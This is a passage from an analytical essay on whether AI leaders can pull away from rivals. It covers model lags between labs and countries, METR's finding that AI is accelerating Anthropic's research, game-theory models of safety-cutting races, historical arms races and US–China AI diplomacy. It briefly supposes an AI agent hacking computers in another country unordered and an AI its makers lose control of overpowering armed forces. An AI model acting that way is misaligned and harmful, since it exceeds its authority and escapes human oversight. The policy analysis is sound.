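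At 14 points a year, though, 8 points should take nearly seven months. Both numbers can be right because models improve in jumps. An open model may catch up with a four-month-old closed model just after a much better one comes out. The leading models may also have been improving faster than the long-run trend. In either case, the four-month figure understates the gap.

Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 put the best American model only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one, as Caixin Global (2026) reported in April. That gap could still mean a lag of several months, because a percentage of a test score depends on where the scale starts. On the ECI, for example, a model with 146 points is 2.7% behind a model with 150, and at 14 points a year it would need more than three months to catch up.

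The Chinese company Moonshot AI came close to the frontier in July 2026 with an open-weight model called Kimi K3. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that, a day after Moonshot announced the model, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In Moonshot's own published results on 35 tests, Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. The outside ranking is better evidence because a company can choose tests that suit its model.

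Alvin Graylin, a fellow at the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, estimates a much shorter lag. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, he wrote in spring 2026 that the gap between the United States and China had narrowed from 12–14 months to two or three, which is less than the smallest gap Epoch measured. His evidence is largely about use and price. In April, four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models, were Chinese, and the newest Chinese models cost about a tenth as much as American ones. But customers may choose a cheap model that is good enough, so a model's popularity is weak evidence of how far it is behind the best.

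The lead among American companies has been less stable than the United States' lead over China. In Epoch's record, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took first place from OpenAI on March 31, 2025, and OpenAI's o3 took it back on April 16. Gemini scored 144.6 and o3 scored 147.1, with overlapping margins of error, so it isn't certain that o3 was better. Graylin adds that the most popular model among users of Cursor, a tool for programmers, changed nearly every month in 2025.

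If first place changes hands this often, no company has much time to turn its lead into a larger advantage. But a country can keep a steady lead while its companies overtake each other. And a change at the top of a public ranking might only mean that one company released its model two weeks before another.

### How selling a model helps rivals

Followers stay close partly because leaders sell access to their models. A rival can send a leading model many questions and train its own model to give similar answers, a technique called distillation. This gives the rival examples of behavior that may have taken the leader months of trial and error to produce, though it doesn't give the rival the leading model's weights.

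Graylin says that most or all labs distill, both from their own models and from each other's. He doubts that copying explains most Chinese progress, because researchers in China publish more than 40% of the world's AI papers. That share is good evidence that Chinese labs can invent things themselves, but it doesn't show how much they also copy, since a capable lab can do both and is probably better at copying than a weak one.

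Copying also helps the leader. Chinese developers usually publish detailed papers with their models. Cursor built what it presented as its own programming model by further training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

Customers can also use a leading model to help with their own research, so a laboratory that sells access to its best model may lose part of its advantage. The forum post *My picture of the present in AI*, which gives an outsider's guesses, estimates that Anthropic's best internal models speed up engineering more than OpenAI's do. It suggests that even Anthropic's public models could be better at this than OpenAI's internal ones, in which case anyone who bought access to Claude might gain more than OpenAI gained from its own models. Google DeepMind's own models seemed much weaker for this purpose, but its researchers might have been using Anthropic's.

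Rivals can learn from a model's answers only if outsiders can use the model. A company can prevent this by keeping the model to itself, but then it can't charge customers to use it.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The strongest evidence that leads could start to grow comes from a single company, Anthropic. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined Anthropic's research from August 12 to October 29, 2026. Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, and about fifteen interviews with staff.

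METR concluded in a report published on November 5 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times as fast. Scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration.

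Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's rough estimate that AI use probably accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. For example, if the old pace was 14 points a year and the new one about 27, AI would account for roughly 10 of the extra 13 points. Employees thought the effect was much larger, saying in informal polls that the newest internal model let them work about twelve times as fast. METR treated this as very weak evidence because they had put little effort into their answers and because faster work by one person doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

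Anthropic had earlier reported a 1.7-fold acceleration. METR's estimate was higher because it had data on newer, unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that someone who saw only the public models could still argue that there was a single jump in spring 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, rather than a lasting change in pace.

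Outsiders can't check most of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about a hundred pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions and say where they depended on missing evidence, but it acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgment far more than is ideal. METR also reviewed public and private versions of a risk report from August and said that the public one understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

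Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a road map" for going faster. This implies that a rival could copy at least some of the speed-up from a written description. A departing employee could presumably pass on the details too, so the advantage may last only while they remain secret.

METR listed several reasons it could be wrong: the index covers tasks that are easy to check, Anthropic may have progressed unusually slowly from 2023 to 2025, and causes other than AI may have mattered more than METR thought. On the other hand, some growth rates had risen further just before the assessment ended, and automating more of the research could speed that research up again.

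Tests may also make AI progress look faster than it is in ordinary work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares popular forecasts with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At OpenAI, the length of tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. Naam had no comparable data from Anthropic, so this doesn't refute METR's estimate, but it is a reason not to assume that a doubling on tests means a doubling in what a company can do.

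METR's report also doesn't show that Anthropic's lead over its competitors is growing, because METR didn't have the same kind of access to them. If OpenAI and Google have sped up just as much, Anthropic's lead, measured in months, hasn't grown.

### OpenAI's pretraining record

OpenAI has also published some evidence. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token, a small piece of text. Researchers measure its errors by its loss, or log-perplexity, which is lower for better predictions. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a loss of 0.91 means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 40%, and a loss of 0.76 means about 47%.

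OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, gives the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on a sample of the company's own code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI began to get groundbreaking results in mathematics when it moved to a model with a loss of about 0.76.

METR researchers then fitted two straight lines to these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). The lines show loss falling by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, seven times as fast.

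Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only a smaller part to automation. On LessWrong, gw (2026) offers a similar explanation in *gw's Shortform*, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the sharp fall in loss is partly delayed progress and should slow when the backlog runs out. The curve also fits an explanation in which AI is improving AI, but that predicts something different for 2027, because the loss could keep falling quickly without a backlog.

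Loss is also a poor guide to a finished model's abilities, because developers train models further after pretraining. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief scientist, Kaplan (2026), calls loss an excellent research tool but points out that it doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. The Chinese news site IT之家 reports some of his figures in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4.5 had a better loss than either, 0.876, but scored only 137.

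A result from Microsoft may be more useful for comparing developers. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft tested its base model on the same code and got 0.819, which it described as close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the two companies divide text into tokens the same way, so their numbers are directly comparable. GPT-5.6 Sol was available in July, which suggests that Microsoft was about four months behind, or less if it had finished its model well before it announced the score.

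OpenAI's mathematical model has a loss of 0.76, which is 0.059 lower than 0.819. Before 2026, OpenAI would have needed 2.7 years to make that much progress, but at the new rate it needs about four and a half months. A lag of that length would once have made little difference to the loss, but it can now separate a model that solves famous problems from one that may not.

### Models the public cannot use

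Rankings of released models understate the leader's advantage. Kaplan's charts include three Anthropic models, from August, September and November 2026, that the company had not released by early December. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model.

Estimates of a leader's lead based on release dates are too low if leaders hold models back longer than followers do, which seems likely when leaders worry about misuse and followers want to attract customers. Suppose a follower releases a model four months after the leader released one of equal ability. If the leader had used its model privately for three months before releasing it, and the follower released its own immediately, the real lag was seven months. If both had held their models back for the same time, the real lag was four months.

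A company can lose some of its lead by delaying a release. Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June 2026 because of its skill at hacking. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Graylin says that by then GPT-5.5, which anyone could use, was about as good at hacking on some tests. Anthropic did have a lead, but a rival had caught up before most people could use Mythos.

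Anthropic has also postponed the start of its next pretraining run by at least six weeks and promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research that makes models more capable. These steps reduce its lead by at most a couple of months, but that matters when the whole lead is several months long. Outsiders cannot confirm when the run was originally due to start.

### Who has the chips

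The American lead over China is much larger in computing power than in models. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (*Foreign Affairs*, January 2026), the political scientist Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, estimated that American companies control about 70% of the world's computing power for AI and Chinese companies about 10%.

A seven-to-one advantage in computing power has not kept Chinese models seven times as far behind on any measure, partly because training a good model takes less computing power than many people assume. McCandlish said in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. A cluster of 30,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, could do that many in about 96 days. A company that already knew the method could therefore copy such a training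 run with far fewer chips than the leader has.

Finding a method takes more chips than applying it, because researchers test many ideas that fail. Companies also need chips to serve customers. Kahl thinks Chinese competitors can't easily match American companies in training larger models or in supplying the computing power that customers' requests require.

The American advantage in chips would become more important if AI systems did the research, because a company could then turn chips into researchers by running more copies. If the United States and China used the same share of their chips for this, and their AI systems were equally good at research and needed the same number of chips to run, the United States would have seven times as many AI researchers. The two countries have had no comparable gap in human researchers. Graylin says that about half of the world's AI researchers come from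 China.

### Market share and world power

Customers have not settled on a single supplier. *Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future*, a study by Cohen, Hage-Youssef and colleagues from the University of Maryland's business school, examined worldwide app-store data for seven AI assistants from May 2023 through December 2025. When one company launched a major product, overall use of AI assistants tended to grow, and there was little evidence that the leading apps took users directly from each other.

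ChatGPT had by far the largest share. Google was using Gemini to protect its wider business and charged little for it, while Claude had far fewer users but earned much more from each. Cohen and his coauthors conclude that the market need not end with one winner, though they expect every strategy to become riskier as growth slows. The data come from a young market in which all the companies could gain users at once, and app stores don't record AI companies' large direct sales to other businesses.

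The study supports Hanson's view that several firms can supply AI at the same time, but it can't show whether one of them could come to dominate the world. Five companies could share the market for assistants until one of them built an AI that could do the company's research without human help, and that company might not be the one with the most customers.

Kahl expects neither the United States nor China to win outright, and calls the likely result an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity. American companies would keep their lead in the most advanced models and the services built on them. Chinese companies would sell slightly worse but much cheaper models around the world and move faster in putting AI into factories, vehicles and other machines.

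He thought this had become more likely in December 2025, when President Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, Nvidia's second most powerful AI chip. The sales would earn money for American firms, but the chips would also help Chinese companies spread their technology. Graylin reports that the decision may have had little effect at first, because Chinese companies needed their government's permission to buy the chips and had reportedly bought none by the spring.

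Kahl's forecast depends on a lead in one area not quickly becoming a lead in the others. This has been true so far. American companies have had the best models since 2023, but China installs 54% of the world's new industrial robots, by Graylin's figures. That would change if the best AI could design better robots and run the factories that make them. Davidson and Kokotajlo disagree about how quickly that could happen.

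### The case against a decisive advantage

Graylin goes further than Kahl and questions whether any lead in AI could be decisive. He sees progress as continuous, along several dimensions and with no finish line, and thinks the advantage goes to whoever uses AI most widely. Jeffrey Ding makes a similar argument about earlier technologies.

Graylin's best evidence comes from the American military, where a model may need more than twelve months to be approved for classified work. He cites reports that the military planned operations against Iran in 2026 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then about 20 months old. The ECI is rising at 14 points a year, so a 20-month delay amounts to about 23 points, roughly three times the gap between open and closed models. A country that promptly uses its second-best models could therefore have better AI in the field than one that takes a year and a half to approve its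 best models.

This is a serious objection to treating a few months' lead in a laboratory as a lead in military power. But approval takes that long because governments have chosen to be careful, and they can change the rules in a crisis. The delay also matters less for a weapon made entirely of software. An intelligence agency that found a way into an enemy's command network wouldn't have to install anything on its own aircraft.

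Graylin also argues that to make the most of a lead of weeks or months, the leading side would have to use an untested system in an immediate, all-out attack, and that the other side would still retaliate. This agrees with what the American generals concluded about the atomic bomb in 1949. Graylin's argument does not rule out that a lead will keep growing until retaliation no longer works.

### If AI begins to drive its own research

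All the evidence of convergence comes from a period when people did most of the research. They read each other's papers, changed jobs and learned from products on sale. If AI systems do most of the research inside one company, using models that no outsider can query, much less knowledge may reach competitors in these ways. Three years of stable lags would then be weak evidence about the lag in the fourth year.

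Pachocki thinks something like this could begin as soon as 2027. He noticed that OpenAI's models solved famous mathematical problems one after another once the company upgraded to the model at 0.76, rather than getting gradually better at them. He expects that AI could similarly produce many improvements in pretraining in quick succession. A laboratory that reached such a threshold four months before its rivals would have four months of discoveries that they could not yet make, and could use them to train its next model. This is close to what Yudkowsky meant by a cliff.

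One earlier acceleration did not work out that way. According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as it did in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which Chinese companies soon learned to build too, and no American company pulled far ahead of the others. The ideas behind that acceleration were simple enough to copy, though, and its first products were on sale within months.

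It is also unclear how close AI is to doing research alone. METR understood that in October 2026 AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though Anthropic's researchers saw signs that this might soon change. METR found no serious bottleneck that would stop progress in the following twelve months, but it was not confident, and its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment. The argument from self-improving AI therefore describes a future condition, which the doubling at Anthropic makes more plausible without showing that rivals can't keep up.

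### What to measure

The most informative measurement would be how fast followers improve after the leader speeds up. If Anthropic doubled its pace around the beginning of 2026 and Chinese laboratories double theirs within a few months, copying still works. If the Chinese laboratories stay at their old pace for a year, a six-month lag grows to nine months and the gap in points triples. In terms of Sytsma's model, this would mean the leader's research was speeding up faster than others could copy it.

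To measure leads in AI, someone would have to date models by when they finished training, not when they were released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased Anthropic models from METR's report. One finished training in July, another in August or September, and the third in September or October. Similar dates for the other companies would show whether Anthropic is ahead of them or just slower to release its models.

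Developers could also test their base models on the same text, as Microsoft did. Most developers divide text into tokens differently, and a model that predicts longer tokens will make larger errors on each one. Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, has suggested removing this difference by measuring the error per byte of text. Pretraining is only part of developing a model, so the comparison would also need tests of the finished models.

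Another measurement could show whether a company's lead in AI helps it pull further ahead or merely persists. The company could give some of its research teams its best internal model and others only models that rivals can buy, then compare their progress. If the teams with the internal model do little better, having it adds little to the company's lead. If they move twice as fast, each month that the company keeps the model private helps it extend its lead. The tasks would have to come from real research, because Naam found that results in ordinary work lag far behind test results.

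Companies have commercial reasons not to publish most of these numbers. Kaplan has proposed that companies track how much AI speeds up their research and allow outside auditors to work on site. METR has now had this kind of access at one company, but measuring whether the lead is growing would require it at two or more.

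## Whether expecting a race causes one

Governments and companies have to act before anyone can reliably measure who is ahead, so they act on what they expect each other to do. Hanson thought that expecting a total tech war could be enough to start one. A simple game-theory model shows when he would be right.

### A game about sharing

The table below shows a version of the earlier game, in which two countries either shared a technology or armed themselves with it. The payoffs are slightly different, and each country now chooses whether to share its results or hoard them without knowing what the other will do. The first country's payoff is listed first.

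| | Second country shares | Second country hoards |
|---|---|---|
| First country shares | 10, 10 | 0, 8 |
| First country hoards | 8, 0 | 4, 4 |

If p is the chance that the other country hoards, sharing is worth 10(1 − p) on average. Hoarding is worth 8(1 − p) + 4p, or 8 − 4p. Sharing is better only if p is below one third.

If an alarming speech raises one country's estimate past that point, it stops sharing. The other country notices and stops too. Each now gets 4 instead of 10, and each can say that it was right about the other. Neither can restore cooperation alone, because a country that shares while the other hoards gets nothing.

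As before, if being the only one to hoard brings a country 1,000 instead of 8, it does better to hoard no matter what it expects the other to do. The same is true of any payoff above 10, which is what each country gets when both share. At 9, sharing is still the better choice if the chance that the other hoards is below one fifth. A technology can therefore make reassurances useless for preventing a race even if hoarding alone brings only slightly more than sharing.

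Hanson's warning fits Yudkowsky's smooth landscape best, because hoarding gains little there and fear causes most of the damage. A landscape with a cliff resembles the game with 1,000 in it. In a steep landscape, the payoff from being the only country to hoard depends on how much that country can build on results the other keeps publishing.

Governments can also be wrong about the payoffs. If hoarding alone would really bring 8 but both governments think it would bring 1,000, they will race just as hard, and each will end up with 4. They would need evidence about the technology, which Hanson asked for in 2008, because assurances of good intentions would not help them.

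### Racing to the precipice

"Racing to the Precipice" (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models how much danger a race creates when everyone knows it is a race. In the model, several teams try to build transformative AI, and only the first to finish wins.

Each team has a capability, between 0 and a maximum μ, that measures how fast it could develop AI without precautions. It chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 runs a 30% risk of disaster.

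The model also includes enmity, e, which measures how much a team minds losing to another. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. Teams do not care who wins when e is 0, and consider a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the next team by Δ. If the leader chooses a safety level of s, the next team can either let it win, which is worth (1 − e)s to the next team, or cut its own safety to just below s − Δ and win, which is worth about s − Δ. Winning is worth more if s is greater than Δ/e, so the leader will be overtaken if it chooses a safety level above that. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.2 and the risk of disaster is 80%. Halving the enmity reduces the risk to 60%. If the lead is at least as large as the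 enmity, the leader can take every precaution and still win.

If none of the n teams knows any team's capability, including its own, they all choose a safety level of μ/(ne), up to a maximum of 1. For two teams, with μ and enmity (e) both equal to 1, the safety level is 0.5 and the risk is 50%. If the same teams knew every team's capability, the leading team would be ahead by one third on average, and the risk would average 67%. If enmity were halved, the risk would be zero without this information and would average about 42% with it.

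Information is dangerous in this model because a team can use it to see when cutting safety would work. A team that does not know its position gains only a slightly better chance of winning by cutting safety a little. If it knows it is just behind, the same cut can turn certain defeat into victory, and the leader has to cut its own safety to prevent this. Public rankings of AI models could do some harm in the same way, especially when the scores are close.

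These results depend on strong assumptions. One is that there is a single winner, which is unlikely in a smooth landscape. The others are that teams choose their safety level once, know exactly how much danger each shortcut adds, and cannot make agreements. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) relaxes the last assumption by letting developers promise to give away part of any enormous profits, which makes losing less bad. *To regulate or not* (2019) assumes that the risk falls only on the developer that ignored safety. This gives developers a selfish reason to be careful, which would be much weaker if their mistakes harmed everyone.

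### When slowing down can last

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing the growth of AI's abilities so that safety research can catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) uses a newer model to examine whether two competing firms would do this voluntarily. Each firm can change its speed at any time, anywhere from a complete pause to full speed. The danger depends on how far the more capable firm's AI exceeds what safety research can handle.

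If the danger is low enough, both firms race. At intermediate levels, racing and pacing are both stable, and each firm does best to copy what it expects the other to do, because the danger depends on whichever firm is ahead. Suppose that each firm is worth 100, that racing adds 5 to its value, and that going past the safe level brings a 10% chance of a disaster that destroys both. If the other firm stays within the safe level, a firm that races gains 5 but loses about 10 in expected value from the added risk. If the other firm is already past the safe level, racing adds no further risk, so the firm simply gains 5.

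Hanson's point therefore also applies to a technology that can kill the winner, since expectations can determine whether firms race even when they compete for profit and understand the danger. In the model, greater danger, more patience and faster progress in safety all favor pacing, but a race remains possible when safety research moves almost as fast as the firms can.

People seem to behave roughly this way in experiments. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players responded to their opponents' earlier choices, and that those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. Their attitudes to risk alone could not explain these choices. A player in an experiment has much less to lose than a government, but the result is still a reason to worry about the follower as well as the leader.

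### Four mistaken races

Governments have several times raced against rivals they had misjudged.

The physicists who urged the United States to build an atomic bomb feared that Germany would build one first. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and in August 1939 Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over. The fear was reasonable, but in 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb would come too late for the war, and German scientists never built a reactor that could sustain a chain reaction.

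American investigators learned most of this from papers they found in Strasbourg in November 1944. The Manhattan Project continued anyway, at a total cost of about $2 billion, and Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left because Germany was not building a bomb. Fear of a German bomb helped produce the weapon that started the arms race with the Soviet Union, but it did not push Germany into a race, because German scientists knew almost nothing about the American project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing research on fission, guessed that the work had become secret, and urged Stalin to start a bomb project.

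The "missile gap" comes closer to what Hanson described. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, American officials and journalists predicted that the Soviets would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged these predictions by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. In September 1961, American intelligence cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, based largely on satellite photographs. The true number was probably about four, and the United States was ahead.

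The Kennedy administration still built 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 656 missiles for submarines. The Soviet Union then expanded its own force, passing the United States in land-based missiles around 1970. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's secretary of defense, said in 1967 that the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. He blamed a cycle in which each side reacted to the other. The Soviet Union might have built many of its missiles anyway, especially after backing down in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, so the mistaken belief probably did more to enlarge the arms race than to cause it.

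The Soviet biological weapons program shows how hard it can be to persuade a suspicious rival that there is no race. President Nixon ended the American program in 1969, and in 1972 both countries signed a treaty that banned such weapons but had no inspections. Soviet officials assumed that the Americans were cheating, and secretly expanded their own program until it employed tens of thousands of people. Ken Alibek, one of its leaders, wrote that he believed the Americans had a secret program until he visited American sites in December 1991 and saw that they did not.

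In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 of the people the weapons program was supposed to protect. Soviet officials may have been looking for an excuse to continue work they already wanted to do when they claimed that the United States had a secret biological weapons program. But the Americans had also made their denials harder to believe. According to the former diplomat Raymond Garthoff, American intelligence had fed the Soviet Union false hints that such a program existed.

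The fourth case, in AI, began in 1982, when Japan started the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year government program to build computers that could reason. In a widely read 1983 book, the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned that Japan could come to dominate the computer industry. The American military started a program called Strategic Computing, which cost about $1 billion over ten years, and Britain planned to spend £350 million on its Alvey program. The Japanese project cost around $400 million, published its work openly and had little commercial effect.

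The Western programs paid for some useful research, though Strategic Computing did not produce the promised intelligent machines. The fear also led to more sharing inside the United States, where computer companies set up a joint research center and Congress relaxed antitrust law in 1984 to make such projects easier. Expecting a race with outsiders can make companies at home cooperate, an effect Hanson tends to overlook in his argument.

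Of these cases, only the missile gap produced a clear cycle of each side responding to the other. The cases were chosen because the fears were mistaken, so they cannot show how often a feared race is real. In a case outside this selection, Stalin was right to think that the Americans were building an atomic bomb, and the CIA was wrong to think that he was years away from having one. The chosen cases do show that governments tend to keep a program going after learning that the reason for it was wrong.

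In all four cases, better information about the rival would have weakened the case for racing. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that information increases the danger, but in their model every team is racing and the teams are often close together. A team can therefore learn that a rival is just ahead, which is dangerous, but can't get the reassuring news that the rival never entered the race.

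### How a warning helped start the AI companies

Fear that Google would control AI helped create some of its strongest competitors. In 2014 Google bought DeepMind, then the best-known laboratory aiming for AGI. The following year Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They and others founded OpenAI that December. Former OpenAI employees who were worried about safety founded Anthropic in 2021.

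Yudkowsky's warnings seem to have played a part. Altman wrote in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to speed up AGI, by getting people interested in it, helping DeepMind find funding and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Hanson worried that if people are told that whoever builds AI first could take over the world, some will conclude that they should be the ones to build it. Altman's remark supports that worry, though he may have been partly teasing a critic.

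It is harder to say how much difference this made. Computing power was getting cheaper, neural networks had started to work well by 2012, and large companies could see the profits, so someone would probably have competed with Google even without a theory about world domination. The warnings more plausibly affected who entered the race and when.

### Is there a race between the United States and China?

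Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, argues in "The Most Dangerous Fiction" (2025) that American talk of a race goes far beyond the evidence, since there was little sign of a Chinese government effort to beat the United States to superintelligence. He fears that this talk could cause a race, and that meanwhile companies and politicians can use it to resist regulation and cooperation. In a 2018 paper, he and the philosopher Stephen Cave pointed out that the rhetoric can do harm even if no race follows, for example by making a careful developer look unpatriotic.

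Chinese policy partly supports his view. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is mostly about getting factories, hospitals and offices to use AI, with a target of more than 70% adoption in some areas by 2027. But in 2017 China announced that it wanted to be the world's leading center of AI innovation by 2030. Even if the government was not racing to build superintelligence, some leading Chinese companies were trying to build it. DeepSeek's founder says his company's goal is AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive spoke in September 2025 about going on to superintelligence.

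The case for racing starts from the 1,000 in the sharing game. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in "Situational Awareness" (2024) that superintelligence would give a country complete military dominance over those without it. If so, it would be dangerous for the United States to come second to an authoritarian government. He also thought that a comfortable lead would make the United States safer, because it could use some of the lead to take precautions. A large lead also improves safety in the Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model. But a government has to gain that lead first, while its rival is also trying to advance.

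In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) accept Aschenbrenner's main assumption, that superintelligence would let its owner defeat a nuclear power, but argue that it leads to the opposite conclusion. China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their survival and might attack it before it was finished. An AI that could overpower China's armed forces could also overpower America's if its makers lost control of it. If they kept control, the few people in charge would have enough power to end democracy at home.

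Katzke and Futerman conclude that governments face a "trust dilemma", in which each prefers that nobody race and will race only if it expects the others to. The original sharing game, with its payoff of 8, has the same structure. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. *Against racing to AGI* adds that one country's decision to race makes its opponents more likely to race, and that supporters of racing overlook this if they treat the opponents' choices as already made.

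Whether the dangers turn the race into a trust dilemma depends on how bad governments think they are. Suppose that winning alone is worth 1,000 and mutual restraint is worth 10. If a disaster is worth -1,000, a government should prefer restraint when the chance of disaster is above about 50%. If a disaster is worth -10,000, because the government cares about everyone who would die, that threshold falls to 9%. Two governments can therefore read the same evidence and disagree about whether they are in a trust dilemma. A government that expects its scientists to control the AI will still want to win.

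Katzke and Futerman's argument is also compatible with ordinary competition. They distinguish a race to superintelligence from an effort to stay ahead in technology generally, which they say was still the dominant American policy in 2024. The distinction was easier to maintain then. If AI does more of its own research, the same models that companies sell could bring superintelligence closer.

### What the two governments have said and done

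The official language has become more like Aschenbrenner's. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled "Winning the Race", opens with the claim that the United States is in "a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won (Gonzalez, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*, 2026). In November President Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026). "SI", short for superintelligence, is the administration's name for AI.

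The policies are less warlike than these statements. The Action Plan is mostly about removing regulations, building data centers and getting other countries to use American AI, and it says little about building a superintelligence before China does. It supports open-weight models, which Chinese companies can download, but calls for stricter controls on chip exports, so in the sharing game the United States would be sharing some things and hoarding others. Three days after the plan came out, China's premier proposed an international organization for cooperation on AI, though China also stood to gain from rules that weakened American control of the technology.

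The two governments have also made some modest agreements. Their officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November President Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* reports that before Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, Trump asked American companies not to slow down, so that they would stay ahead of China. He also said that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Xi instead spoke about keeping AI "always under human control", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists among the results a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel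 for reporting incidents.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that such a channel would first require each country to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on which incidents to share. An obvious example is an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country without anyone ordering it to. Without a warning, the victim could easily mistake the accident for an attack.

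On November 10, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips Chinese companies rent abroad. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterward that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that the agreement would not affect the competition, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

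The Shenzhen agreement is weak. It does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance, or which military actions count as major. The agreement also does nothing to slow AI development. A country could keep the promise and still build a system that gave it a decisive advantage, as long as a person gave the final order.

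This is not a total tech war by Hanson's definition. In September the two countries agreed to lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction, American companies could still sell some advanced chips to China with a license, and Chinese companies were publishing models that Americans used. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might be close to the most the relationship allowed. He told a panel that the United States was ahead but China was close enough to believe it could catch up. The teams in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model take the greatest risks in that situation.

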